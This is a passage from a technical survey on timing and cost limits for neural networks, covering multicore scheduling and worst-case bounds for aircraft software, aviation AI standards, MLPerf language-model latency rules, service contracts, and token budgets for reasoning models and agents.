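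Finding the shortest schedule is NP-complete. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues simplified an earlier formulation for an exact solver, but on random graphs with 50 nodes the solver still needed 54 minutes or more on average. A faster heuristic took no more than about two minutes per graph. It ranks each layer by the longest chain of work from that layer to the end, takes the highest-ranked layer whose inputs are ready, and places it on the core where it can start soonest. If the core would have to wait for data, the heuristic tries repeating the earlier layers on that core.

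The cores exchange data through shared memory. Each sender-receiver pair shares an array for the data and a counter that shows whose turn it is. The sender waits until the receiver has copied the previous data, then writes the new data and raises the counter. The receiver then copies the data and raises the counter. Four cores need 24 arrays and counters in total, and 20 cores would need 760. Because of certification costs, safety-critical systems rarely use more than four cores at once.

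For the main experiment, the researchers used a network modelled on GoogLeNet, an image-recognition network from 2014. It starts with two large convolution layers, followed by two modules with four independent branches each. To bound the time for the whole schedule, they added up the layers' time bounds on each core. Wherever cores exchange data, the sum continued from the slowest core's total.

| | One core | Four cores | Reduction |
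|---|---|---|---|
| Bound, whole network | 29.0 billion cycles | 26.8 billion | 8% |
| Bound, part with parallel branches | 4.81 billion | 2.60 billion | 46% |
| Measured, whole network | 2.42 billion | 2.22 billion | 8% |
| Measured, part with parallel branches | 0.272 billion | 0.186 billion | 31% |

The overall gain is small because the two large convolutions account for 83% of the single-core bound, and ACETONE does not split a layer. In the schedule, each of the four cores calculates both convolutions in full. Even if the branches took no time, the bound would fall by only 17%. A user could redesign the network to have more parallel branches, but the tool does not do this automatically.

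The measured times don't confirm the bounds, because the two come from different chips. The team ran the code on a Texas Instruments Keystone II with four ARM Cortex-A15 cores, but calculated the bounds for another ARM-based processor, the LPC2138, since OTAWA has no model of the Keystone II. The matching 8% figures are also weaker support than they look. On the Keystone II, the part with parallel branches saved 86 million cycles, less than half of the total saving of 200 million, and the times for the other layers don't account for the rest.

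A larger gap is that Aït-Aïssa and colleagues don't analyze the delays caused by shared memory. When two cores request data at once, one has to wait, and analyzing one core's program can't show when this will happen. They instead add a margin to every bound to cover these delays. In their measurements, most layers took about as long on four cores as on one, but loading the input took 3.34 million cycles on four cores and 0.98 million on one. A margin large enough for a convolution could therefore be far too small for loading the input. The experiment demonstrates a way to generate parallel code that engineers can analyze, but it doesn't yet guarantee a response time on a real four-core computer.

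### A processor without shared memory

*MultiVic* (Kirschner, Dudzik and colleagues, 2025) describes a processor that removes most of this interference. Each core works only from its own private memory. A separate management core moves data between the private memories and the main memory on a timetable that engineers fix before the program runs. Each private memory has two access ports, so the management core can use one without delaying the core that is calculating. Older predictable processors gave each core fixed time slots on a shared connection, which limited how much data each could fetch.

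Main memory access times still vary, so the timetable has to reserve the longest time each access could take. The design also works only if the flow of data does not depend on the input, which is true of standard convolutional networks but not of networks that skip layers for easy images.

The researchers built versions of the processor on a reprogrammable chip and had each multiply two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices 100 times. At its highest clock speed, the eight-core version would take a median of 4.33 seconds per run. The 16-core version needed a quarter fewer cycles, but its crowded wiring limited the clock to 118 megahertz instead of 168, so it would take 4.65 seconds. Run times varied very little. However, the eight-core version would do only about 250 million multiplications per second, which is slow for image recognition. Kirschner and colleagues have not yet run a whole network on the processor,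 because the compiler that would produce the timetable is future work. The design makes a tight bound possible, but they have not published one.

### Isolating tasks on a graphics processor

Graphics processors are much faster, but their timing is hard to bound. Programs compete for memory, and hardware and driver software that the manufacturer controls decide much of what runs when. Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026), in *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, tested how well three NVIDIA mechanisms protect one network from another on the same chip:

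- Multi-Process Service lets several programs run together with less switching between them, but reserves nothing for any of them.
- Multi-Instance GPU divides the chip into physical partitions with their own computing units and memory. It exists only on certain models, such as the A100, a chip for data centres.
- Green Contexts reserve computing units through software and also work on small Jetson boards, but the programs still share memory.

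For each network, the researchers searched for the highest rate at which it could process images without a late answer. They then started a second copy of the network, gradually increased its load, and counted how often the first copy was late.

With Multi-Instance GPU, a medium-sized network was almost never late. The largest networks were sometimes late when the second copy ran at a high rate, so even physical partitions did not isolate them completely. Reserving units also slows a network down. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a Green Context with half the computing units cut the maximum rate of ResNet18, a small image network, from 127 images per second to 70.

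Green Contexts failed to isolate the networks on that board because the networks shared a power limit. Two networks together drew nearly 20 watts, the board's limit, and the clock repeatedly dropped to about half its maximum speed. Each network kept its reserved computing units, but the units ran more slowly. On the Orin AGX, which has the same architecture and a 50-watt limit, late answers almost disappeared at the same clock setting. An engineer who relies on such partitions therefore has to budget power and cooling as well. Even then, the partitions only make late answers less frequent and don't guarantee a maximum response time.

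### What measurements can support

Martín and colleagues measured the maximum rates in that study, accepting each rate after three confirming batches of 1,000 images without a late answer. By the rule of thumb that Bloomfield and Rushby apply to failure rates, 3,000 on-time answers support 95% confidence that fewer than one answer in 1,000 is late, provided that the runs are independent and resemble real use. ConvNeXt Large, one of the biggest networks, reached 52 images per second on the A100. At that speed, one late answer in 1,000 would mean one every 19 seconds. By the same rule, supporting a rate of one in a billion for a program that runs once a second would take 95 years of testing without a late answer.

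Engineers can instead add a safety margin to the longest time they have measured, but the resulting limit can be too low if their measurements miss a slow run. In the ACETONE measurements, one layer took about 0.5 million cycles in nine of ten runs and 1.02 million in the other. An engineer who had seen only the nine faster runs and added 20% would have set the limit at about 0.6 million.

Statistical methods fit a distribution to the longest times from many runs and extrapolate to a time that the program should exceed with a probability of, say, one in a billion. The result is reliable only if the tests include every condition that slows the program in flight. If the test board never reached its power limit, for example, extrapolating from those times would not predict the clock speed dropping by half. Measurement is still often the only option for complex commercial chips, since static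 analysis needs hardware details that manufacturers may not publish.

### Making sure the code still computes the same thing

A bound on response time is of little use if the code on the aircraft gives different answers from the network that the developers tested. Small differences are hard to avoid because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216, so adding 1 twice changes nothing, but adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. A programmer or compiler that reorders additions to speed up a loop can therefore change the result. Storing the network's numbers with fewer bits to save memory or time changes the result more.

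Valot, Fabre and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation*, define code as preserving a network's semantics, or meaning, if it still meets every accuracy limit that the trained network met. This condition is weaker than requiring results identical to the last bit, which would tie the aircraft's computer to the software and hardware used for training.

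They turn this into a limit on how far the two sets of answers may differ. For the largest error, the calculation is simple:

largest error of the code ≤ largest error of the trained network + largest difference between the two

If the designer allows an error of 1.0 and the trained network is never off by more than 0.55, the code may differ from the network by up to about 0.45. Other accuracy measures need different formulas, and the strictest resulting limit applies.

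Valot and colleagues, from Airbus Helicopters and ONERA, tried this on two neural networks for helicopters. The first estimates the aircraft's weight. Its strictest limit came from R², the share of the variation in the true values that the network explains. The trained network reached 0.841, only just above the required 0.83, so the code's output could differ from the network's by at most 0.008. On 4,288 test samples, C code on an embedded processor differed by at most 0.0000007. A standard 16-bit number format also passed, with a difference of 0.003, but bfloat16, which uses the same amount of memory with fewer digits of precision, failed with 0.02. ACETONE can't handle this network's recurrent layers, so the engineers rebuilt it by hand in another tool. They used ACETONE for the second network, which estimates loads on the aircraft, and its code also differed by at most 0.0000007, against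 a limit of 0.015.

The method lets one team check accuracy against the true values and another check only that the code agrees with the trained network. However, an untested input could exceed the largest difference found in a set of samples, just as it could exceed the longest measured running time. Valot and colleagues leave a proof for all inputs to future work. They also compiled the code without optimization, so an optimized version would need a new comparison.

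### The aviation standard and EASA's guidance

ED-324, numbered ARP6983 in the United States, is a draft standard for aviation products that use machine learning. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation equipment, and its American counterpart SAE International set up a joint committee in 2019 to write standards for AI. EUROCAE opened the draft for comments in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the US aviation regulator that month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still lists ED-324 among the standards under development. EUROCAE's target for a document with supporting information was June 2027.

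Valot and colleagues describe the process in the draft as two rounds of development. Developers first design, train and test the network. They then write a precise description of it, leaving out anything that concerns only training, and programmers implement that description on the aircraft's computer and verify the result. Semantics preservation allows the accuracy tests from the first round to count for the finished code. The description has to be complete, but ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number type, such as 127 + 1 in 8-bit integers. A working group is writing a stricter version of ONNX for safety-related uses.

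The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published similar objectives in a "concept paper". Neither document prescribes particular tools or methods. Both leave the programming to DO-178C, the existing standard for airborne software, which provides most of the timing and resource checks. If a failure would be "Major", meaning that it significantly reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, DO-178C already requires a review of the code that covers worst-case execution time, memory use and competition for shared resources. The deadline and the memory limit come from the requirements for the aircraft function. A bound on execution time from OTAWA for code generated by ACETONE could serve as evidence that the program meets its deadline, if OTAWA has a model of the processor used on the aircraft.

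The draft standard and the 2024 version of the concept paper cover only networks that finish training before they enter service, and only functions whose failure would be classified as Major or Minor, the least critical classes. They exclude networks whose late answers could cause a crash. In June 2026, EASA released a further version of the concept paper for a ten-week consultation. This version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and more advanced automation.

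EASA is also writing binding rules. In November 2025, it proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had yet to publish its responses. The proposal contains general standards for systems that assist people or work with them, and EASA plans a second proposal to adapt those standards to individual areas of aviation.

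## Response-time limits for language models in the MLPerf benchmark

An occasional slow answer from a chatbot does little harm, so engineers can specify its response time with percentiles instead of the worst-case bounds that aircraft computers need. MLPerf Inference, a set of speed tests for computers that run trained models, is a detailed public example. The industry consortium MLCommons publishes results about twice a year. Chip makers and cloud companies compete for the highest throughput, measured for language models in tokens per second. A result counts only if the computer also answers quickly and accurately enough, so the rules also serve as a behavioural requirement.

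### How a test works

Each test fixes a model, a set of prompts and an accuracy target. In the "Closed" division, all participants must run the same model, which makes their results comparable. The "Open" division also allows retrained or different models. A program called the load generator sends the prompts and times the answers. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* describes the patterns in which it sends them, called scenarios:

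- In the offline scenario, it sends all prompts at the start. The score is the throughput, with no limit on response time.
- In the server scenario, it sends prompts at random times. The score is the highest average load at which 99% of requests stay within the limits.
- In the single-stream scenario, it sends each prompt as soon as the previous answer is complete. The score is the 90th percentile of latency.

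Some language models also have an interactive scenario, which works like the server scenario but has tighter limits.

Random arrivals make the server scenario harder than evenly spaced requests at the same average rate would. The load generator uses a Poisson distribution, which describes requests that arrive independently. At an average of 10 requests per second, the probability that exactly k arrive in a given second is 10ᵏ × e⁻¹⁰ / k!. The probability that 20 or more arrive is about 0.35%, so the server faces at least twice its average load for one second roughly every five minutes. A computer with no spare capacity would build up a queue and miss its response-time limits.

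Chatbots usually display an answer while they are still generating it, so MLPerf limits two times. Time to first token is the wait between sending a request and receiving the first token of the answer. Time per output token, as NVIDIA's documentation defines it, is the average gap between consecutive tokens after that. Together they give the time for the whole answer:

total time = time to first token + (number of tokens − 1) × time per output token

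Version 4.0 of the benchmark, released in March 2024, set server limits for Llama 2 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters, of 2 seconds for the first token and 200 milliseconds for each later token. At these limits, a 500-token answer takes 2 + 499 × 0.2 = 101.8 seconds. Version 5.0, released in April 2025, added an interactive scenario for the same model with limits of 450 and 40 milliseconds, which reduce the total to 0.45 + 499 × 0.04 = 20.4 seconds.

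MLPerf applies each limit separately, at the 99th percentile. One request in a hundred may exceed the first limit and a different one may exceed the second, so as few as 98% of requests may meet both. An answer can also stall midway, because the time per token is an average. A 500-token answer whose tokens normally arrive every 20 milliseconds could freeze for 10 seconds and still meet the 40-millisecond limit.

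### How the limits have tightened

The table gives the 99th-percentile limits for the main language models and the round that introduced each. The last column shows the formula's result for a 500-token answer.

| Model and scenario | Round | First token | Each later token | 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, server | 4.0 (March 2024) | 2 s | 200 ms | 102 s |
| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 5.0 (April 2025) | 6 s | 175 ms | 93 s |
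| Llama 2 70B, interactive | 5.0 (April 2025) | 0.45 s | 40 ms | 20 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, server | 5.1 (September 2025) | 2 s | 100 ms | 52 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, interactive | 5.1 (September 2025) | 0.5 s | 30 ms | 15 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 5.1 (September 2025) | 2 s | 80 ms | 42 s |
| DeepSeek-R1, interactive | 6.0 (April 2026) | 1.5 s | 15 ms | 9 s |
| GPT-OSS 120B, server | 6.0 (April 2026) | 3 s | 80 ms | 43 s |
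| GPT-OSS 120B, interactive | 6.0 (April 2026) | 2 s | 15 ms | 9 s |

The strictest limit per token fell from 200 to 15 milliseconds in two years. The limit for the first token did not fall steadily, partly because prompts have become longer and the system has to process the whole prompt before it can answer. The speed test for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, uses prompts that average 5,000 tokens, while Llama 2 70B can handle only 4,096 tokens in total.

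The limits reflect what hardware could do as well as what users want. MLCommons said in 2025 that it set the original Llama 2 limits according to the uses and hardware of the time. For the interactive version, it analyzed industry research, user surveys and the speed of services such as ChatGPT and Perplexity in late 2024. It concluded that a typical user needs 20 to 50 tokens per second, and set the 99th-percentile limit at 40 milliseconds per token, or 25 tokens per second. A company that writes its own requirement can use the same method, but its users may need different limits.

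### Why serving more users slows each one down

To generate a token, a processor has to read the model's parameters from memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. If several requests are in progress, the processor can read the parameters once and generate the next token for each of them. This is called batching, and it is the main way a server increases throughput.

Suppose that reading the parameters takes 10 milliseconds and that each request in the batch adds 0.5 milliseconds. A single user would get a token every 10.5 milliseconds, and the server would produce 95 tokens per second. A larger batch raises the total but lengthens everyone's wait for the next token:

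| Limit per token | Largest batch | Total tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 10 | 667 |
| 40 ms | 60 | 1,500 |
| 80 ms | 140 | 1,750 |
| 200 ms | 380 | 1,900 |

Tightening the limit from 200 to 80 milliseconds reduces this server's throughput by 8%, but tightening it from 40 to 15 milliseconds reduces it by 56%. A service with strict limits therefore needs many more computers to serve the same number of users.

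Batching also affects the time to the first token. A new request may have to wait for room in the batch, and processing its prompt can delay the tokens of other requests. Lambda, a cloud company, reported a version 6.0 server run in which a change in scheduling cut the 99th-percentile time to the first token from 2,903 to 2,001 milliseconds, while the time per output token rose from 9.58 to 10.28 milliseconds. The limit per output token was 80 milliseconds, so the server could have generated text at a seventh of its speed and still met it.

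Results from the chip maker NVIDIA give a rough idea of how much the limits reduce throughput. In version 6.0, a system with 288 processors ran DeepSeek-R1 at 2.49 million tokens per second offline and 1.56 million in the server scenario, which is 38% less. In NVIDIA's best results per processor, the gap was 18%.

In the interactive scenario, batches are small and much of the processor's arithmetic capacity is idle. Version 6.0 therefore allows speculative decoding for DeepSeek-R1, in which a small add-on to the model guesses up to three further tokens and the full model checks them in a single pass. The speed depends on how many guesses are right, so MLCommons (2026) prohibits participants from training the add-on further, because they could tune it to the benchmark's prompts and achieve speeds that customers would not get with their own prompts.

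### Why a speed limit needs an accuracy floor

A participant could also gain speed by making the model worse. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the data to read, which would cut the reading time in the example above from 10 milliseconds to 5. Under the 15-millisecond limit, the largest batch would then grow from 10 to 20, doubling the throughput. Under the 40-millisecond limit, throughput would rise by only 17%. Tight response-time limits therefore give participants more reason to sacrifice precision. AMD advertised 2.7 times the throughput on Llama 2 70B with 4-bit numbers compared with 8-bit numbers, without loss of accuracy. However, the 4-bit result came from a newer chip, so lower precision explains only part of the gain.

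MLPerf permits lower numerical precision if the answers stay accurate enough. The reference version of DeepSeek-R1 answers 81.91% of the test questions correctly, and participants must reach at least 99% of that score, which is 81.09%. On 4,388 questions, this allows about 36 more wrong answers than the reference version gives.

Accuracy is harder to measure for open-ended answers. For Llama 2 70B, MLPerf uses ROUGE scores, which measure how much wording an answer shares with a reference answer. Participants must reach 99% of the original model's scores, or 99.9% in a stricter version. But "The medicine is safe for children" and "The medicine is not safe for children" share nearly all their words, so a high score is weak evidence that an answer is correct. According to version 5.1 of *Benchmark Suite Results*, answers must also be more than 90% as long as the original model's, which average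 294 tokens. Without that rule, a system could reduce computation by giving shorter answers.

For GPT-OSS 120B, MLCommons measures speed and accuracy on different tasks. In the speed test, the model summarizes health articles at "low" reasoning effort. In the accuracy test, it solves difficult mathematics, science and programming problems at "high" effort, with answers of up to 32,768 tokens. To prevent participants from using a fast configuration for one test and an accurate configuration for the other, MLCommons repeats the science questions in the configuration used for the speed test and checks that the average summary is within 10% of the reference length. The response-time limits apply only to the summaries, so a passing result doesn't show how quickly the computer solves the difficult problems.

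The most direct way to gain speed is to use a smaller model. The Closed division forbids this, so when AMD removed parts of Llama 3.1 405B to make it faster, it entered the result in the Open division. A company that buys a service usually doesn't care which model it uses, as long as the answers are good. The company's requirement can leave the choice of model open, as the task contracts of Gravara and colleagues do, but it then needs to set a minimum accuracy, measured on its own customers' questions.

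### What the limits leave out

MLPerf Inference tests a computer rather than a complete service. MLCommons (2026) acknowledges that its load generator and the model run in a single local process, whereas customers reach most language models over a network. A customer of a cloud service also waits for the connection, security checks and the provider's queues. Requests in the test arrive randomly at a constant average rate, so it includes brief bursts but no morning peak or sudden rush after a news event.

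The gap between the measured response time and the user's wait is larger for reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and many services hide this text from the user. MLPerf counts the reasoning as output, so the "first token" it times is usually the first token of the reasoning. Reasoning and answer together average 3,880 tokens. Suppose 3,380 are hidden reasoning and 500 are the visible answer. At the server limits, the user sees the first word after 2 + 3,380 × 0.08 = 272 seconds, about four and a half minutes. At the interactive limits, the wait is still 52 seconds. A requirement for such a service should measure the time to the first visible token or to the complete answer, and it may also need to limit the length of the reasoning.

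The tests also treat each request as independent, but an agent that writes software may call the model hundreds of times in one session, and each call includes the session's history so far. According to *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), long agent sessions now dominate the traffic of commercial language models. No MLPerf Inference limit in the table covers an agent's whole task. If an agent makes 20 calls and each produces 300 tokens at the interactive limits for GPT-OSS, the task takes about 130 seconds, plus the time its tools need.

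MLCommons has started to fill some of these gaps. Digital Matters' *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that the latest round, in September 2026, added a coding agent on a small local machine and a test that times the whole process of answering a question from a collection of documents, including finding passages, ranking them and generating the answer. The help assistant that answers from product manuals follows a similar process.

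In a separate benchmark, MLPerf Endpoints, the load generator connects to a service over a network, as a customer would. Version 1.0, from November 2026, uses recorded coding and office tasks with many steps. According to Workato, a software company that contributed to the tasks, there are more than 900 sessions with over 30,000 requests. NVIDIA (2026) found that in the longer sessions, the text the model has to take into account grows from a median of about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark compares the agent's tool calls with reference values to check that a faster server hasn't made the model worse.

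Endpoints reports how a service performs at different numbers of simultaneous requests and leaves customers to choose the combination of throughput and speed that suits them. MLCommons plots only the combinations that participants actually measured, because performance can drop sharply between two of them. This gives buyers more information than a single score, but they have to set their own limits, and a comparison can mislead if they consider only one measure. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports that NVIDIA's new system has more than ten times the throughput per watt of its predecessor "at the same response speed". The figures for the model Kimi K3 are:

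| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 (provisional) |
|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, in total | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second, per user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| First token, 90th percentile | 2.3 s | 4.7 s |
| Power | 60 kW | 101 kW |

Throughput per kilowatt rose by a factor of 11, and both systems generate at least 50 tokens per second for each user on average. But the 90th-percentile time to first token is twice as long on the new system. A contract that limited this time to 3 seconds would rule out running the new system this way, though the system might meet the limit with fewer simultaneous requests.

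### A contract with a timeout and fallbacks

MLPerf's limits don't specify what should happen to the slowest 1% of requests. Chraiti and Saimler (2026), in *AI Sessions for Network-Exposed AI-as-a-Service*, propose a contract that does. They have in mind a mobile network operator that supplies the connection and the model together, and so can control delays in both. The contract sets six numbers. For a help assistant whose answers are at most 200 tokens long, they might be:

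| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Time to first response | At most 1 second |
| 95th percentile of total time | At most 8 seconds |
| 99th percentile of total time | At most 10 seconds |
| Hard timeout | 20 seconds |
| Minimum probability of completion before the timeout | 99.5% |
| Minimum sustained rate | 25 tokens per second |

The token rate, response length and time limits must be consistent with each other. At 25 tokens per second, a 200-token response takes about 9 seconds, including the wait for the first token, so the 99th-percentile limit is achievable. At the same rate, a 500-token response would take 21 seconds and time out.

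The completion probability also limits how much a provider could improve its percentiles by abandoning slow requests and counting only completed answers. Under this contract, every answer that misses the timeout counts as a failure, and no more than one answer in 200 may fail.

The contract also lists fallbacks, for example a smaller model and then a keyword search of the manuals, and the provider may degrade the service only in that order. Each session is tied to a particular model version and location, so the provider can't silently switch to a cheaper model when it is busy. Before a session starts, the operator provisionally reserves computing and network capacity, then confirms both or releases both, because a reserved processor is of little use behind a congested connection. If the reservation fails, the customer receives a specific reason, such as a lack of computing capacity or an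 expired deadline. When a user moves and a different site has to take over, the operator sets up the new session before ending the old one.

The contract is weaker than MLPerf on accuracy. It names a "quality tier" for the model, but none of the six numbers measures whether the answers are right. The provider can therefore meet every term even if the approved model version gives poor answers. A customer would have to add a minimum accuracy requirement like MLPerf's for the main model and each fallback.

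Chraiti and Saimler tested their proposal only in a simulation, which added up random delays for queueing, computation and the network. Their system had shorter delays and fewer violations than an ordinary cloud service, especially under heavy load. But the comparison favours their system because it could turn users away, and they counted violations only among the sessions it accepted. The simulated cloud service accepted every request, and they counted all its late answers. If 1,000 people ask for help, the system accepts 600 and six get a late answer, the violation rate is 1%, although 406 people didn't get an answer in time. The results don't include the share of sessions rejected, so they can't show whether the system served more people on time. An operator could also meet the contract by accepting very few sessions, unless the customer adds a minimum share of requests to accept at a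 stated load.

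## Limiting what reasoning models and agents may spend

A language model can meet a limit on time per output token and still be expensive to run, because that limit doesn't restrict the number of tokens. A reasoning model keeps reasoning until it outputs a marker that ends this stage, and an agent keeps calling the model and its tools, such as a file editor, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. The model's own output therefore determines the cost, whereas the ACAS Xu networks need the same memory for every encounter. Whoever pays needs a budget in tokens or money.

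### Why one request costs many times another

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, costs $50 per million output tokens. A 500-token answer costs 2.5 cents on its own, but about $1.03 if the model first generates 20,000 tokens of reasoning.

Each call an agent makes to the model includes the history so far, so the agent's costs grow faster than its number of steps. If every step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, the model reads 110,000 tokens over 10 steps and 1.64 million over 40 steps, about 15 times as many. Providers give large discounts on text that the model has recently processed, but input can still be the largest part of the bill.

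*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured the token use of eight models from 2025. Each model tried four times to fix each of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens per task as a chat about code. When the same model repeated the same problem, its highest token use was on average twice its lowest, and up to 30 times in extreme cases. Human estimates of difficulty predicted token use poorly. Of the problems that experts expected to take under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The models' own forecasts correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and were systematically too low.

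Spending also depends on the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) compares coding agents on a common set of tasks. Google's Gemini 4 Neon scored 59 at an average of $6.86 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 both scored 58, at $12.61 and $15.47.

### Effort settings

Many providers let customers choose how much a model reasons. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* reports results for that model's five settings on the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of knowledge, coding and science tasks:

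| Effort | Score | Output tokens, all tasks | Minutes per task | Seconds until the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Extra high | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

Raising the effort setting from low to medium adds nine points and uses 1.8 times as many tokens, while raising it from high to max adds two points and uses 2.1 times as many. On an earlier version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found a wider spread in token use for Claude Fable 5.1, which used 11 times as many tokens at max as at low. For agents, the setting also affects the number of steps. In an office-work test by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Opus 5 averaged 76 turns per task at high effort and 103 at max.

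An effort setting changes the average cost per task but doesn't limit what a single task can cost. The published figures can't be used to set that limit either, because Artificial Analysis (2026) divides the total cost by the number of tasks, which hides how much the most expensive ones cost. The averages also depend heavily on which tasks are run. GPT-6 Astra at max effort cost $3.26 per task in Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) and $6.24 on a later version of the index, at the same token prices.

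### Cutting off the reasoning

The simplest limit is a hard cut-off, which stops the model after a set number of tokens. The limit is exact for the tokens it counts, but the output can end mid-sentence. If the model is still reasoning when it reaches the limit, the customer pays but gets no answer.

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to force an early answer instead. When the reasoning reaches the limit, a program inserts the marker that ends it, optionally followed by the words "Final Answer:", and the model then gives its best answer so far. The researchers compared this "budget forcing" with limits written into the prompt, using a model with 32 billion parameters and 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition. They tested all the problems at each limit.

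| Method | Tests within the limit | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced early answer | 5 of 5 | 56.7% |
| Token limit in the prompt | 2 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Limit on reasoning steps in the prompt | 3 of 5 | 36.7% |

The model couldn't reliably count its tokens, and when limited to fewer steps it wrote longer ones. The methods differ less clearly in score than in control. The 56.7% score came from using the technique in reverse, adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop so that it reasoned for longer. Without any forcing it scored 50.0%, only three problems more than with a token limit in the prompt.

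Muennighoff and colleagues also tried generating answers repeatedly until one was short enough. With a limit of 3,500 tokens, this took an average of 655 attempts per problem, which defeats the purpose of a budget.

### Training a model to keep to a stated length

A forced answer comes from unfinished reasoning. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a small model to plan for the limit. They added an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each mathematics problem and rewarded the model according to this formula:

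reward = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens too long receives a reward of 0.7, while a wrong answer of exactly the right length receives 0, so the training favours correctness over the limit. A second version, L1-Max, treats the requested length as a maximum, and its reward falls gradually for answers that exceed it.

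At limits of 512 and 1,024 tokens, the trained models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the same base model with budget forcing. L1-Max was as accurate as a comparison model with no stated limit, although that model's training had also kept its answers under about 4,000 tokens.

Aggarwal and Welleck report a mean length error of about 3% on mathematics. That figure compares the average length with the requested length, so answers that are too long offset those that are too short. The root-mean-square error, in which they do not offset each other, was 18%, or about 380 tokens on a request for 2,048. The mean error rose to 21% on general reasoning questions and 41% on general knowledge, neither of which was part of the training. Longer training halved the error on general reasoning. A stated length is useful for planning average costs, but the system still needs a hard limit on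 length.

The method soon spread beyond the original small model. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes a Korean reasoning model that uses the L1 rewards with five limits from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) extends the idea to agents. After each step, the agent receives the number of tokens it has left, and before the next step it must state how many it will use.

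### Budgets for a whole agent run

An agent limited to 2,000 tokens per call can still make a thousand calls, so the budget has to cover the whole run. Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, tested a cap on the whole run. An open model with 30 billion parameters repaired short faulty programs. After each attempt, the model received the number of hidden tests its version had passed. The cap of 1,532 tokens allowed about two attempts. Each row of the table covers 544 runs on 136 tasks.

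| Condition | Solved | Average tokens per run |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Cap, not mentioned in the prompt | 53.5% | 630 |
| Cap, with an irrelevant sentence in the prompt | 60.7% | 602 |
| Cap, with the budget stated in the prompt | 57.9% | 609 |

The cap that the prompt didn't mention stopped 253 runs. Judging by the solve rates, about 109 of those would have succeeded with more tokens and the other 144 would have failed anyway. The uncapped runs had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens, and the 136 runs that reached it must have used most of the tokens. Each additional solved task therefore took about 47,000 tokens, compared with 1,179 per solved task under the cap. Whether the extra tokens are worth using depends on the value of a repaired program. A cap between the two limits might have kept many of the successes with far fewer tokens, since on a second set of tasks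 the share solved rose from 63.0% with one attempt to 82.4% with four.

Nabi and colleagues found that stating the budget in the prompt helped no more than adding an irrelevant sentence of the same length. A countdown after every turn made no difference. This fits the poor results for token limits in *s1*'s prompts and suggests that a model needs training before it can use such information. But the experiment used short tasks and fairly small models, so larger agents may respond differently.

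Allowing an agent to spend more doesn't always improve its results. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to turn a language model's abilities into cheaper programs, with a cap of 5 million tokens per run. The cap stopped 21 of the 60 runs. When those 21 were repeated without it, some improved substantially, but the number of all 60 results that were worse than the underlying language model fell only from 48 to 47. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy peaked at intermediate cost, and that the most expensive runs tended to view and edit the same files repeatedly. A limit on repeated actions could stop such a run earlier than a token cap would.

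Budgets also differ in what they count. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* counts only the tokens that agents generate, although input tokens made up most of the cost of the coding agents that Bai and colleagues studied. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (2026) sets separate limits on output tokens and tool calls but counts only successful calls. An agent that keeps retrying a broken tool would never use up its tool budget, so it also needs a limit on retries.

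Retry loops are a known cause of large bills. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, collected 63 reports of agents that overspent, from users and developers of 21 software frameworks. The reports show that overspending recurs, but not how common it is. Many tools add up the cost only after each call, so an agent that has spent $9.50 of a $10 limit can make a $1 call and overspend before the tool reacts. A safer program reserves the highest likely cost before each call and refuses the call if the remaining budget can't cover it. In one of Khan's tests, this kept all 30 runs within the limit, while the baseline exceeded it in all 30.

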